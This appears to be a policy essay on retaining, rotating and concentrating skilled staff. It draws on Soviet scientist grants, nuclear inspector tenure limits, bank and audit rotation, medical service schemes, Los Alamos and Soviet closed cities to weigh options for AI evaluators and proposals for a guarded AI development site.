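Governments and charities can also pay people to stay. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, public money for its huge scientific workforce nearly disappeared. Some scientists earned as little as $7 a month and others went unpaid. Western governments worried that weapons scientists would sell their skills abroad. In December 1992 the financier George Soros promised $100 million to support former Soviet scientists, and his foundation began with emergency grants of $500 each, about a year's salary.

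In *Saving Soviet Science*, Ganguli (2017) measured what the grants achieved. More than 28,000 scientists received them, so the $500 payments alone must have cost at least $14 million. The foundation wanted to pay people within months and had no time to judge their research, so it required applicants to have at least three publications in approved journals since 1988.

This cutoff makes the study convincing because scientists with two publications and those with three were probably very similar in talent and ambition, so later differences between them likely came from the grant. Ganguli found that the grants more than doubled the number of papers that scientists near the cutoff later published. They also made scientists more likely to stay in science, and the effects lasted.

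The evidence on emigration is less clear. In theory, a cash grant could reduce emigration by giving a scientist enough to live on at home, or increase it by paying for her ticket abroad. In the 2011 version of the study, Ganguli found that the individual grants seemed to prevent emigration only in Moscow. Outside Moscow, where salaries were lower and there were fewer other jobs, the grants mainly kept people in science.

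The foundation also gave $1,000 to each of the highest-scoring scientists to share with their research teams, and these grants seem to have made emigration easier. According to Ganguli, the money kept the scientists publishing and therefore attractive to foreign universities. A government that funds AI safety research to keep researchers at home could have the same problem, because becoming better known also brings researchers more job offers.

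The study measures the effect on scientists who only just qualified, so it provides little evidence about top scientists. It also comes from a labour market unlike today's AI industry. With $500, a scientist could put off leaving physics to become a trader, whereas an AI researcher who leaves one laboratory usually has another well-paid research job waiting. The closest parallel is probably an evaluator in a government institute who earns much less than she would at a company. A bonus might keep her, but it would have to close a large part of the pay gap, which could be hundreds of thousands of dollars a year.

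### Why surveys are weaker evidence than moves

Ball and Gerber (2005), in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*, used a survey to study the fear behind many of the Western programmes, which was that Russian scientists would go to work for rogue states. Their conference paper on the survey, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, covers 602 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists. About 20% said they would consider working in countries such as North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Scientists with American or other Western grants were significantly less likely to say so, but those with Russian grants were not.

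Ball and Gerber concluded that Western assistance worked. That may be right, but funders didn't award the grants by lottery or at a sharp cutoff. Western funders may have chosen scientists who already had friends in the West and would have refused to work for North Korea anyway. The result for Russian grants rules out the explanation that grants of any kind go to more capable and more contented people, but scientists who liked the West may still have been more likely to apply for Western money.

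The larger problem is that saying one would consider a job is very different from taking it. Taking a job in Iran requires an offer, a way out of Russia and a family willing to go. If the survey represented its population accurately, one scientist in five was open to such work. Yet Schweitzer wrote in *Swords into Market Shares* (2000) that few Russian weapons scientists had sold their secrets by then, while tens of thousands had left their laboratories for work such as trading and repairs.

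Records of actual moves have gaps too. *Bioweapons from Russia* (Issues in Science and Technology) reports that about 300 former scientists from Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, had emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere, but that nobody knew how many had gone to countries of concern. A former bioweapons laboratory director wrote in his memoir that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in 1992 because he was desperate for work. A count of emigrants would have missed him if he had sold his advice without leaving Russia.

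Some scientists also passed on knowledge without moving. Parrish and Robinson (2000) found that the danger had partly shifted from emigration to training foreign specialists inside the former Soviet Union. For security reasons, Russia closed a course for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg in 1998. An exit control would not have stopped that course, because it was taught in Russia.

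The survey of Chinese-American scientists has similar weaknesses. Xie and colleagues collected 1,304 responses between December 2021 and March 2022, and 61% of respondents had thought about leaving the United States. Of those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for more. The researchers ran the survey for an organisation that Asian American scholars had set up in response to the prosecution of a professor. They had no national list from which to draw a random sample, and they warned that self-selection and pressure to give socially acceptable answers probably exaggerated the Initiative's effect.

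Thinking about leaving is a poor guide to what people will do. In the same survey, 61% had thought about leaving and 89% wanted to contribute to American leadership in science, so at least half of the respondents must be in both groups. Many of them were probably worried about their future but had no plan to move.

Surveys are better at explaining moves than predicting them. As reasons for feeling unsafe, 67% of respondents cited government investigations and 65% cited anti-Asian hate and violence. Ending the investigations would therefore have addressed only part of the problem. Junior faculty and holders of federal grants were the most likely to consider leaving, so a government could use the survey to see whom it might lose first. A survey of AI researchers in China could serve the same purpose, though people whose travel needs official approval may not answer honestly.

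### Paying people compared with restricting them

No study has tested restriction and payment on the same group of people, so any comparison has to allow for very different settings. The restrictions had some of the intended effect. The visa cap kept foreign workers out, and non-competes made inventors change jobs less often. But researchers found displacement wherever they looked for it. American companies added foreign jobs for nearly half of the visas they failed to get, and Michigan lost influential inventors to other states.

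The Soros grants were cheap because salaries had collapsed. They had a large effect on whether people kept working in their field, but a weaker and less consistent effect on where they lived. In AI, most of the money spent on retention payments goes to people who would have stayed anyway, and that is the main cost of making them.

Suppose Norland has 200 safety-critical staff and 20 leave the country each year. The government offers all 200 $100,000 a year to stay, and departures fall to ten. The programme pays 190 people a total of about $19 million to keep ten who would otherwise have left, or $1.9 million for each person kept. If the government could predict which 40 people were most likely to leave, and paid only them, it would spend at most $4 million, or $400,000 for each of the ten. Employers can often make that prediction better than a ministry can, since they know who has been interviewing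 elsewhere.

Much of the harm from an exit ban comes later and through other people's decisions, which makes the ban look cheaper than grants. If it kept the same ten people in Norland but led five foreign engineers to turn down jobs there, the government would gain five people on net, and some of those it kept might do poor work because they didn't want to be there. The grant holders in Ganguli's study, by contrast, had chosen to continue, and they published more.

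The evidence is stronger for paying people than for restricting them when a government needs skilled work done well, such as evaluating models or securing a cluster. A government that mainly wants to stop a few people from taking secrets to a rival may care less about how well they work at home, and restricting them could prevent the loss of secrets, which payment can't guarantee. None of these studies measured whether secrets leaked, so they can't show how often such a restriction would succeed.

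## Assignment and rotation of inspectors, doctors and AI staff

Governments and employers also make rules that move people between posts. Some rules send people for a fixed time to posts that attract too few volunteers, such as a clinic in a remote district. Others rotate inspectors to keep them independent of the companies they inspect. An inspector who works beside the same managers for ten years may come to like them, accept their explanations too readily or hope for a job with them.

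Moving people wastes experience, because an inspector who knows every weak point of one plant has to learn the next one from the beginning. It also raises turnover, since some people resign rather than uproot their families. Protecting independence can therefore conflict with filling posts, because a limit on years at one site creates more vacancies, which are hard to fill in places where few people want to live. But people may accept an unpopular post more readily if they know when they can leave it.

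### Inspectors who live beside nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear plants, has nearly 50 years of experience with such limits. Its resident inspectors work full time at one site and live nearby. NRC's *Benchmarking*, a comparison with other federal agencies, counts 119 of them at 57 locations. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2021) reported about 148 at 67 facilities in October 2013.

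*Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (Callan, 1997) describes the programme's early history. From 1974 to 1976, the NRC tested five arrangements, ranging from inspectors in regional offices to inspectors in the control room around the clock. It chose full-time inspectors at the plant, and the first 20 started in fiscal year 1978. Congress worried that inspectors would lose their objectivity through daily contact with plant staff. The NRC responded with several safeguards, including a three-year limit at any one site, which it has since raised three times.

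| Limit at one site | In force from | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | By 1980 | Fear that inspectors would lose their objectivity |
| 5 years | 1981 | High turnover, at a time when inflation and mortgage rates made moving expensive |
| 7 years | 1997 or 1998 | An expected saving of $1.75 million in moving costs |
| 10 years | September 2025 | Continued difficulty in filling posts |

The reasons for all three increases were money and recruitment, not a finding that inspectors stay objective longer than the NRC had thought.

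Inspectors paid part of the cost of relocating. In 1983 the NRC estimated that each would lose about $7,700 on average. It had already asked Congress for permission to pay more of their expenses, but Congress was unwilling. In November 1983 GAO, Congress's auditor, published *NRC Needs Alternative to Mandatory Relocation for Maintaining Objectivity of Resident Inspectors*. GAO agreed that periodic moves make inspectors more objective, but thought the NRC had better ways to protect objectivity than forcing everyone to move on a schedule.

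The NRC does use other methods. Its March 2025 manual chapter, *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities*, defines objectivity as freedom from both partiality and antagonism towards a company. Managers should talk with their resident inspectors several times a week. They must also watch each inspector at work at least once a year, where practicable, and record a judgement of the inspector's objectivity. Among other things, they consider whether the inspector checks the company's information independently and whether the facts support the findings. Each inspector also spends at least a week a year inspecting another site.

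These checks cost much less than moving a family, but they depend on managers noticing a gradual change. A manager who visits once a year could easily miss problems that an inspector has stopped reporting. A successor who doesn't share the inspector's habits is more likely to find them.

### How much turnover the limit caused

In 1997 Callan reported that inspectors were leaving faster and had less experience than three years earlier.

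| | 1994 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time so far at current site, resident inspectors | 1.79 years | 1.36 years |
| Average time so far at current site, senior resident inspectors | 2.33 years | 2.13 years |
| Share of all resident inspectors leaving the programme during the fiscal year | 11.0% | 22.3% |

The five-year limit can't directly explain most of this. If every inspector stayed exactly five years, and arrivals were spread evenly, the average time so far would be 2.5 years. Senior inspectors averaged close to that, but junior inspectors averaged little more than half of it, so many must have left long before reaching the limit. Of the 39 people who left the programme in fiscal year 1997, 22 took other jobs within the NRC and 17 left the agency, only one of them to retire. Some may still have left early because they expected a forced move, but Callan did not establish the cause.

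Recruitment was the more serious problem. By 1997 the NRC was getting almost no internal applicants for vacant posts and often hired from outside the agency. It sent some trainees to plants within six months of hiring them, before they had qualified. A rule meant to improve inspection can make it worse if the replacements are beginners.

The same problem led to the latest increase. In *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* (June 2025), an NRC commissioner wrote that compulsory moves every seven years made posts harder to fill and keep filled. The decision, recorded in *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025), also lets inspectors work from home full time for up to three years at the end of a tour, so that they need not move again immediately. *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) reports that seven resident offices fell below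 90% of full staffing during 2025, although that was better than in previous years.

Other agencies' experience suggests that a longer limit will help only a little. The table uses the NRC's own comparison.

| Agency | Limit at one site | Experience |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board | None since 2022; before that 3 to 5 years, loosely enforced | Had to advertise some posts several times |
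| Energy Department, facility representatives | None | Most stay for their whole career, but the department still hires contractors to cover vacancies |
| Agriculture Department, food inspectors | None | Most move to other jobs in the department after 4 years |
| Naval Criminal Investigative Service | 2 to 4 years, with extensions at some posts | Sets limits according to how hard each post is to fill |

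The safety board and the Energy Department both struggle to fill posts that have no limit, so remote locations and pay must account for part of the NRC's difficulty. The safety board also lost several residents at the end of their tours, usually because they had settled near their sites and did not want to move back to Washington. A government that sends AI evaluators to a remote cluster for a few years could lose them the same way when it calls them back.

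The naval investigators' tours are kept short to staff difficult overseas offices, not because anyone worries that an agent will become too friendly with a company.

### Whether the limit protected objectivity

The evidence for the benefit is weaker than the evidence for the cost. Callan wrote that the five-year limit appeared to have helped, but relied on the agency's experience and gave no measurements. The NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) reports that when the NRC's staff proposed a ten-year limit in 2025, they concluded that existing safeguards would detect any loss of objectivity. The Inspector General had recently criticised the agency because one NRC manual set a flat limit of seven years while another allowed exceptions, a contradiction that could make inspectors appear to have a conflict of interest. The NRC resolved the contradiction by deleting the flat limit.

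The commissioners have asked for an assessment of how the ten-year limit affects recruitment and retention, but not of how it affects objectivity. Researchers could study that too, by checking whether inspectors report fewer problems in their eighth year at a site than in their third, and whether a new inspector soon finds old faults that the previous one never reported. The second test is better, because inspectors may report fewer problems in the eighth year if the plant's owner has repaired the earlier ones.

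Another reform will complicate any such study. In March 2026 the NRC adopted changes to its reactor inspections. Together with other changes made or proposed since 2025, they cut routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). Inspectors with fewer hours will probably find fewer faults, however long they have been at the plant.

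### Bank examiners who take turns

American banking offers a stronger test of whether the choice of inspector changes the result. At most smaller banks with a state charter, the state's own regulator takes turns examining the bank with a federal one, either the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation or the Federal Reserve. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this alternation to compare how strict the state and federal regulators are.

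The comparison between federal and state examiners is fair because the schedule was fixed in advance and both applied the same rules to the same bank. Federal examiners' lower ratings therefore can't be explained by their visiting only banks in trouble. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the sample covered examinations from 1996 to 2010 at state banks with assets under $10 billion. Each bank had an examination every 12 or 18 months. Examiners rate banks from 1, the best, to 5, and the main sample included only banks rated 3 or better.

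Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners did, according to the published version of *Inconsistent Regulators*. State examiners then partly reversed these downgrades by raising ratings more often when their turn came. In an earlier version of the study, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) found that banks under federal examiners also reported more bad loans, held more capital relative to their assets and earned lower returns.

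A tougher rating may not be more accurate, but the researchers found more bank failures in states whose regulators were especially lenient compared with the federal ones, which suggests that leniency hid real problems. This result is less certain than the main one because it compares different states, and the lenient ones may have had weaker economies or riskier banks. The researchers attribute part of the gap between state and federal ratings to local banks' influence over state regulators and part to differences between the agencies' staff.

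The study compares two agencies, so it can't show what happens when one agency replaces one examiner with another. A new examiner from the same state regulator would have had the same employer and faced the same local pressure. For AI, this suggests that alternating between organisations may matter more than alternating between individuals. Suppose a government institute and a company paid by the developer took turns testing the developer's models, switching every six months. If the institute consistently reported twice as many serious problems, the public would have evidence that the company was lenient, which replacing the company's staff would not reveal.

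### Auditors who must hand over their clients

In the United States, the partner who leads a listed company's audit must hand it over after five years and can't work on that client's audit for another five. The audit firm can remain the same, so its financial interest in keeping the client doesn't change.

Two studies of audit partner rotation reached different conclusions. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) studied audits in China, using data on the corrections that auditors required before companies published their accounts. Auditors required corrections more often in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The departing partner probably became more careful because someone else was about to check the work, while the new one brought a fresh view. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021) used data from the American audit regulator and found no sign that audits get worse the longer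 a partner stays with a client, and little benefit from changing partners. Audits took more hours and earned lower fees after a rotation than towards the end of a partner's time with the client.

The studies measured different things in countries with different enforcement, so both may be right. American audit firms also prepare for handovers years ahead, which would reduce the disruption and possibly the benefit. If the Chinese result arose because departing partners work harder when a successor will see their files, an AI evaluation organisation could get some of the benefit without moving anyone, by having a second evaluator repeat a random sample of tests.

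### Doctors sent to places short of doctors

Compulsory medical service is the main peacetime example of filling posts by rule. In a 2010 paper in the World Health Organization's journal, Frehywot and co-authors identified 70 countries that had used it at some time. They grouped the schemes into three types: those that make service a condition of working for the state, those that combine compulsion with incentives such as easier entry to specialist training, and those that compel service without incentives. Depending on the country, the rules covered doctors, nurses, midwives or other health workers. South Africa has required a year of community service from new doctors since 1998.

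Most of these schemes withhold a doctor's full registration, degree or salary until the service is complete, or impose a large fine on those who don't complete it. A new doctor can refuse to serve, but can't practise independently without full registration. Because refusal is possible, the schemes avoid much of the conflict with laws against forced labour. But they depend on a power that governments lack over AI staff, because an alignment researcher needs no licence to work. A government could create similar pressure only where it controls something researchers want, such as funded training or a security clearance.

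The schemes clearly put doctors in posts that would otherwise be empty, but it is harder to establish whether the doctors stay afterwards. In a 2015 Cochrane review, Grobler, Marais and Mabunda looked for rigorous studies of any policy for getting health workers into underserved areas. Only one study met their standards, and it was about national health insurance in Taiwan.

Weaker evidence comes from the US National Health Service Corps, which pays for medical training in return for a few years of service in areas short of doctors. Pathman, Konrad and Ricketts (1992) followed rural doctors for about nine years. By the end, 12% of the Corps doctors were still in their original practice, compared with 39% of other doctors. The comparison doesn't show that the obligation itself made doctors leave, because the other doctors had chosen their practices freely, while many Corps doctors had gone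 where the programme needed them.

Bärnighausen and Bloom (2009) reviewed programmes of this kind and found that participants were less likely than other doctors to stay at their first site, but more likely to work in some underserved area in the long run. Many had probably joined because they already wanted to do such work.

A clinic can manage with a new doctor every year or two, because medical training is much the same everywhere and patients have familiar illnesses. But a security engineer at a frontier training cluster has to learn systems that exist nowhere else. If she leaves when her obligation ends, its operators lose most of what she learned, and a series of two-year conscripts would never build up that knowledge.

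### Orders and offers in AI

AI developers and governments have started to move staff for both purposes. Most of these moves depend on somebody's consent.

| Move | Purpose | Order or offer |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators, promised by Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2026 | Independent checks | A voluntary promise by the companies, which assigns nobody |
| Anthropic's transfer of about 150 product engineers, August 2026 | Filling security, reliability and privacy posts | A reassignment by the employer |
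| Secondments to and from government AI institutes | Filling posts and sharing skills | An agreement between two employers and, usually, the employee |
| Microsoft's relocation of staff from China, 2024 | Moving skilled staff to other countries | An offer |

The promises by Anthropic and OpenAI resemble the NRC's programme most closely, because outsiders would work inside the companies they examine. But the NRC employs its inspectors and has legal authority over the plants, so a company can't remove an inspector it dislikes. A developer that admits evaluators voluntarily can stop doing so. An evaluator whose organisation fears losing access therefore has a reason to soften criticism, and limiting the years an evaluator spends at one developer would not change that.

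Evaluators also learn more valuable secrets than nuclear inspectors do. The NRC can send an inspector to another company's reactor for a week without much commercial risk. An evaluator who moved from Anthropic to OpenAI after two years would bring detailed knowledge of a direct competitor's unreleased models. The developers could insist on strict confidentiality terms or a gap of several months between placements. A six-month gap after every two years would leave a fifth of evaluators between placements at any time, though they could use the time to write up methods or test published models.

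The promises were less than three months old at the start of December 2026. Nobody can complete a two-year term under them before September 2028, so they can't yet provide evidence on how rotation affects evaluators' independence or willingness to stay.

Anthropic's transfer is the closest of the four to an order, because an employer decides which work it pays for, though the engineers can still resign. The transfer changed people's work more than their location. A transfer like this can fill security posts quickly because the engineers already know the company's systems, but a product engineer still has to learn how attackers think. Anthropic also gave up whatever those 150 people would otherwise have built, and a smaller developer could hardly spare so many.

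In a secondment, one employer lends a person to another for a fixed time. The US Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies exchange consenting staff with universities and some non-profit organisations for up to two years, which can be extended by two more. A government AI institute could use it to borrow an academic or a researcher from a non-profit evaluator. The Act doesn't cover ordinary companies, so the institute would need another arrangement to borrow an engineer from OpenAI. That engineer might be very useful but should not test OpenAI's models, because she would expect to return to the company.

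In May 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that Microsoft had asked some 700 to 800 people in China, mostly engineers working on cloud computing and AI, to consider moving to countries such as the United States, Ireland, Australia and New Zealand. They could decline and stay. A voluntary offer avoids resentment, but the employer can't choose who accepts. Engineers with young children or elderly parents may stay, however valuable they are. Those who accept also need visas, which the host country can refuse.

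### What rotation would cost a group of 40 evaluators

Suppose Norland has 40 qualified evaluators and moves each of them to a different developer every two years. Each evaluator needs six months to learn the new developer's systems and does no useful testing in that time. On average, a quarter of the evaluators, or 10 of the 40, are learning. If they can do half of a normal workload while they learn, the loss falls to the equivalent of five evaluators.

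The length of the term makes a large difference at first and very little later.

| Term at one developer | Share of time spent learning | Working time lost, in evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 20 |
| 2 years | 25% | 10 |
| 5 years | 10% | 4 |
| 7 years | 7% | 3 |
| 10 years | 5% | 2 |

Some of this loss would occur without any rule, because people change jobs. If evaluators would otherwise stay with one developer for five years on average, Norland would lose the equivalent of four evaluators anyway, and the two-year rule would add six to that loss. Extending a term from seven years to ten saves only about one evaluator in 40. Learning time is therefore a weak argument for the NRC's latest change, which makes sense mainly as a way to recruit and keep people.

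Norland could also have each new evaluator overlap with the one leaving. The NRC plans on a handover of about three months for resident inspectors at nuclear fuel facilities (NRC 2026). With the same overlap, each of Norland's evaluators would add 21 months of coverage in a 24-month term, so the 40 evaluators could cover 35 posts instead of 40. At any time, five of those posts would have only a learner, leaving 30 with an experienced evaluator, the same number as without the overlap. But the departing evaluator could explain which tests the developer's systems tend to distort and which engineers answer candidly. That might shorten the learning period, and cutting it from six months to four would recover the work of more than three evaluators.

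Norland could lose more from resignations than from the time evaluators spend learning new posts. With two-year terms, 20 of its 40 evaluators move each year. If one move in ten leads an evaluator to quit, Norland loses two people a year on top of normal departures. It can replace them if qualified people are looking for work. If none are, and the remaining evaluators keep quitting at the same rate, about 31 will be left after five years.

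The number of resignations would depend heavily on where evaluators work. Several leading developers have offices in San Francisco or London, so an evaluator there could change developers without moving house. Moving was the part of rotation that nuclear inspectors and their families found hardest. An evaluator at a remote guarded cluster would have to move, so a two-year term that might be tolerable in San Francisco could drive people away in Abilene.

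## The argument for a single guarded site, tested on past weapons programmes

Some proposals would put frontier training clusters, and in many cases the people who work on them, at one or a few guarded sites. Supporters often point to the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs and housed its bomb designers behind a fence at Los Alamos, New Mexico. The Soviet Union later built closed cities for the same kind of work. Both programmes are useful tests of the idea because historians now know a good deal about which secrets leaked and what happened to the staff.

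### The proposals

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the best-known case for a single guarded site in "IV. The Project", part of his essay *Situational Awareness*. Fortune (2025) reports that he self-published the 165-page essay in June 2024. He predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will take charge of building superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than any human. The leading developers would merge more or less voluntarily, perhaps under defence contracts, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. They would face extreme vetting, constant monitoring and "reduced freedom to leave". Aschenbrenner calls this a forecast more than a recommendation, but he argues that no other option is sane. Fortune links him to a $1.5 billion hedge fund, so he may gain financially if investors share his expectations of AI.

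A milder version would share the project among allies. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a partnership in which countries such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands contribute money, talent and chip-making capacity. The US government would probably make the final decisions, and the clusters would be in the United States under American guard. The partnership would start with a pilot and later absorb private projects by getting the newest chips first, perhaps exclusively.

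The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, wants to concentrate hardware to stop superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead. The treaty would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a hundredth of the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold. Within 120 days, every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a declared site open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to reach the banned level, so a smaller cluster could hardly break the rule in secret. Owners would keep their chips and large data centres could stay where they are, so there would be many monitored sites rather than one central compound.

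Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, reject a single government compound but want large data centres in remote areas. They compare this with the Cold War practice of placing missile silos far from cities, so that an attack on the silos would kill fewer civilians.

In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, the Chinese government builds a "Centralized Development Zone" beside the Tianwan nuclear power station. It sends most new chips there and gradually moves researchers into secure housing on the site. The scenario illustrates how such a zone might work but is not evidence that one would succeed.

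Aschenbrenner's and Belfield's plans depend on four premises: advanced AI is a decisive strategic asset, separate companies cannot protect it, concentrating the work makes it easier to protect and inspect, and the necessary people will come and stay. MIRI's treaty depends much less on the last premise, because it moves chips but leaves researchers where they live.

### Whether advanced AI is a decisive asset

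Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a few months in superintelligence could decide a war. Hendrycks and colleagues write, for example, that an AI system able to locate every nuclear submarine would threaten a rival's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

However, leads in AI have been too short to look decisive. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States stopped development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

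Supporters can answer that a short lead might grow if AI systems took over AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues consider a tenfold acceleration, which would fit five years of ordinary progress into six months, though that figure is an assumption. A government doesn't need to be certain of a danger before paying for protection, but how much it should pay depends on how likely the danger is. Moving a whole research field to a guarded site is one of the most expensive kinds of protection.

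### Whether companies can protect it themselves

RAND describes five levels of security for model weights. The third should stop criminal gangs and disloyal staff, and the top two are meant to withstand determined states. In September 2024 Belfield wrote that no company had reached even the third. Companies may have improved since then, but outsiders have few ways to check. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that an attacker could spy on most AI developers through a single unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program.

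Weak security at AI companies does not by itself justify moving them to a single guarded site. Defence contractors do secret work in their own buildings under government vetting and rules, and AI developers could do the same. Aschenbrenner himself compares the likely arrangement to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

Strict security puts whichever company adopts it first at a disadvantage, because its researchers work more slowly and may leave for a competitor with fewer rules. American law also generally stops a private employer from turning away non-citizens unless the government requires it, as Belfield points out. He therefore expects companies to reach the top levels of security only if the government requires all of them to do so and helps them. That is a good argument for a compulsory standard, but the standard could apply at five separate offices as well as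 at one shared site.

### Whether concentration makes protection and inspection easier

The strongest argument for concentration is that it makes inspection easier. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, governments would update their lists of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. One possible rule is that inspectors must be able to reach every site within 12 hours of landing at an international airport. If a country spread its chips over too many sites to monitor, the treaty's technical body could make it use fewer. Concentrated chips are also easier to disable if a government breaks the agreement. Scher and colleagues see no workable alternative at present except destroying the chips, but they think secure monitoring hardware could make concentration unnecessary after two to five years of development.

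The advantage of a single site is less clear for protecting secrets. Suppose five developers each have 200 people who know their most valuable secrets, and one of those thousand people is a spy. While the developers are separate, the spy can steal about a fifth of the secrets. If all thousand people move to one site and share their work, the spy can steal everything. The site's managers can prevent this by dividing the staff into sealed groups, but then the project loses much of the benefit of bringing them together.

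A single site is also a single target, as the Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf showed on a smaller scale. Burying it would help against missiles, though insiders and hackers could still get in. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that underground construction would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

Supporters could answer much of this objection by proposing several guarded sites, since developers can now train one model across distant data centres. Belfield considers a spread-out cluster but warns that it would cost more, protect information less well and be harder to monitor. Inspectors need a manageable number of sites, which could be one or twenty.

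### Whether the people would come and stay

Aschenbrenner expects researchers to move to the site out of a sense of duty and to find life there tolerable, since they already spend their evenings and weekends together in San Francisco.

Belfield is less optimistic. Staff at the most secure American facilities work in small, stuffy rooms without windows and may not bring their own phones. They disclose their finances, sexual preferences and drug use to investigators, and may need approval to attend a conference abroad. He thinks such conditions would severely damage recruitment and retention and slow research. The vetting might exclude citizens with relatives in a rival state, as well as most foreigners.

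The government could pressure researchers by controlling the chips they need. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that the Defense Production Act may let the President direct so much computing power to a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model, though lawyers disagree about whether this would work in practice. The President couldn't use the Act to order researchers to join the project, but those who wanted to keep training frontier models in the United States would have to work there. Others could move abroad, work on smaller models or retire on what they had already earned.

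A government could also guard the machines and let most researchers use them from a city. Only operators and guards would then have to move to the remote data centres that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, but hackers could attack the network connection.

### Los Alamos

The laboratory at Los Alamos opened in April 1943 on an isolated plateau about 35 miles from Santa Fe. Its director, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, first thought about a hundred scientists and technicians would be enough. By early 1945 more than 5,000 people lived there, including families. Aschenbrenner's estimate of a few hundred researchers may also be too low, because the people who design something need many others to build, test and guard it, and to feed the staff.

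Oppenheimer recruited the first scientists in person at their universities, and often could not tell them exactly what they would do. Many came because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and because colleagues they admired had already agreed. The army had planned to put the scientists in uniform, but the physicists Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher objected, and the laboratory stayed under civilian management through a contract with the University of California. Rabi still refused to move there and came only as a visiting adviser. The army later filled many technical posts with conscripts trained in science or engineering.

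Guards checked passes at the gates of Los Alamos, and censors read the mail, which all went to a post office box in Santa Fe. At first, staff could leave the surrounding part of New Mexico only for work or a personal emergency. They could visit Santa Fe but could not tell anyone there what they did. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted each scientist to know only what his own task required. Oppenheimer persuaded him to allow regular open discussions inside the fence, because the scientists solved problems faster when they understood each other's work.

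The laboratory tested a bomb in July 1945, 27 months after it opened. By then at least four people there had given secrets to the Soviet Union.

| Person | Work at Los Alamos | How the secrets left |
|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Physicist in the theoretical division | Met a courier at his sister's home in Massachusetts and in Santa Fe |
| Theodore Hall | Physicist, recruited from Harvard at 18 | Contacted Soviet agents while on leave in New York, then met couriers in New Mexico |
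| David Greenglass | Army machinist | Gave sketches to the courier who also met Fuchs |
| Oscar Seborer | Army engineer | Not publicly known; historians identified him only in 2019 |

Fuchs did the most damage. He was a German refugee and a communist who had become a British citizen in 1942, and the Americans relied on British checks when he arrived with a British team. He described the plutonium bomb to the Soviets in detail, and Hall independently confirmed parts of his account. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American design. Historians often estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two.

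The fence did not stop Fuchs and Hall because they had permission to be inside it. Neither spied for money, so a search for debts or sudden wealth would have found nothing. A complete ban on leaving the site might have delayed their reports, but they would have carried the same knowledge out at the end of the war. The open discussions that helped the laboratory succeed probably also helped them understand the whole bomb.

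Fuchs had already spied in Birmingham and New York before he reached Los Alamos, so his case doesn't show that a dispersed project would have kept its secrets better. Los Alamos lost secrets to the Soviet Union, a wartime ally, through sympathisers who worked there. Germany and Japan had no sympathisers inside and seem to have learned almost nothing useful, although they had every reason to try.

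The Manhattan Project was also less concentrated than its reputation suggests. Only its bomb designers worked together at the guarded laboratory in Los Alamos. The project enriched its uranium at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and made its plutonium at Hanford in Washington state, sites more than a thousand miles apart and both far from Los Alamos.

Staff stayed on the Manhattan Project largely because of the war. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left at the end of 1944, after he learned that Germany had given up on a bomb, and many senior scientists returned to universities within months of Japan's surrender. An AI project might have to keep its staff for a decade without a war to motivate them.

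### The Soviet closed cities

The Soviet Union used much more compulsion. In 1946 it chose the small town of Sarov, about 230 miles east of Moscow, for its first nuclear weapons laboratory. It removed the town from maps and gave it the code name Arzamas-16. Nine more nuclear cities followed, and by the early 1990s they had roughly 700,000 residents. Prisoners did much of the early building. The state assigned graduates to their first jobs for about three years, and some learned where they were going only on the way. In the early years residents generally couldn't leave even for a holiday. The government relaxed that rule in the 1950s, but guards still controlled who came in and out.

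In return, residents had better food, housing, schools and pay than most Soviet citizens. Many came to like living there, and after 1991 a good number wanted to keep the fences, which also kept out crime.

Compulsion and privilege together produced excellent weapons science. Andrei Sakharov and his colleagues at Arzamas-16 tested a thermonuclear device in 1953 and a more powerful two-stage bomb in 1955, using ideas they had largely worked out themselves. This is strong evidence that people confined to a guarded site can do original work, but weaker evidence that the confinement helped, because the Soviet leadership also gave the closed cities its best graduates and first claim on scarce materials.

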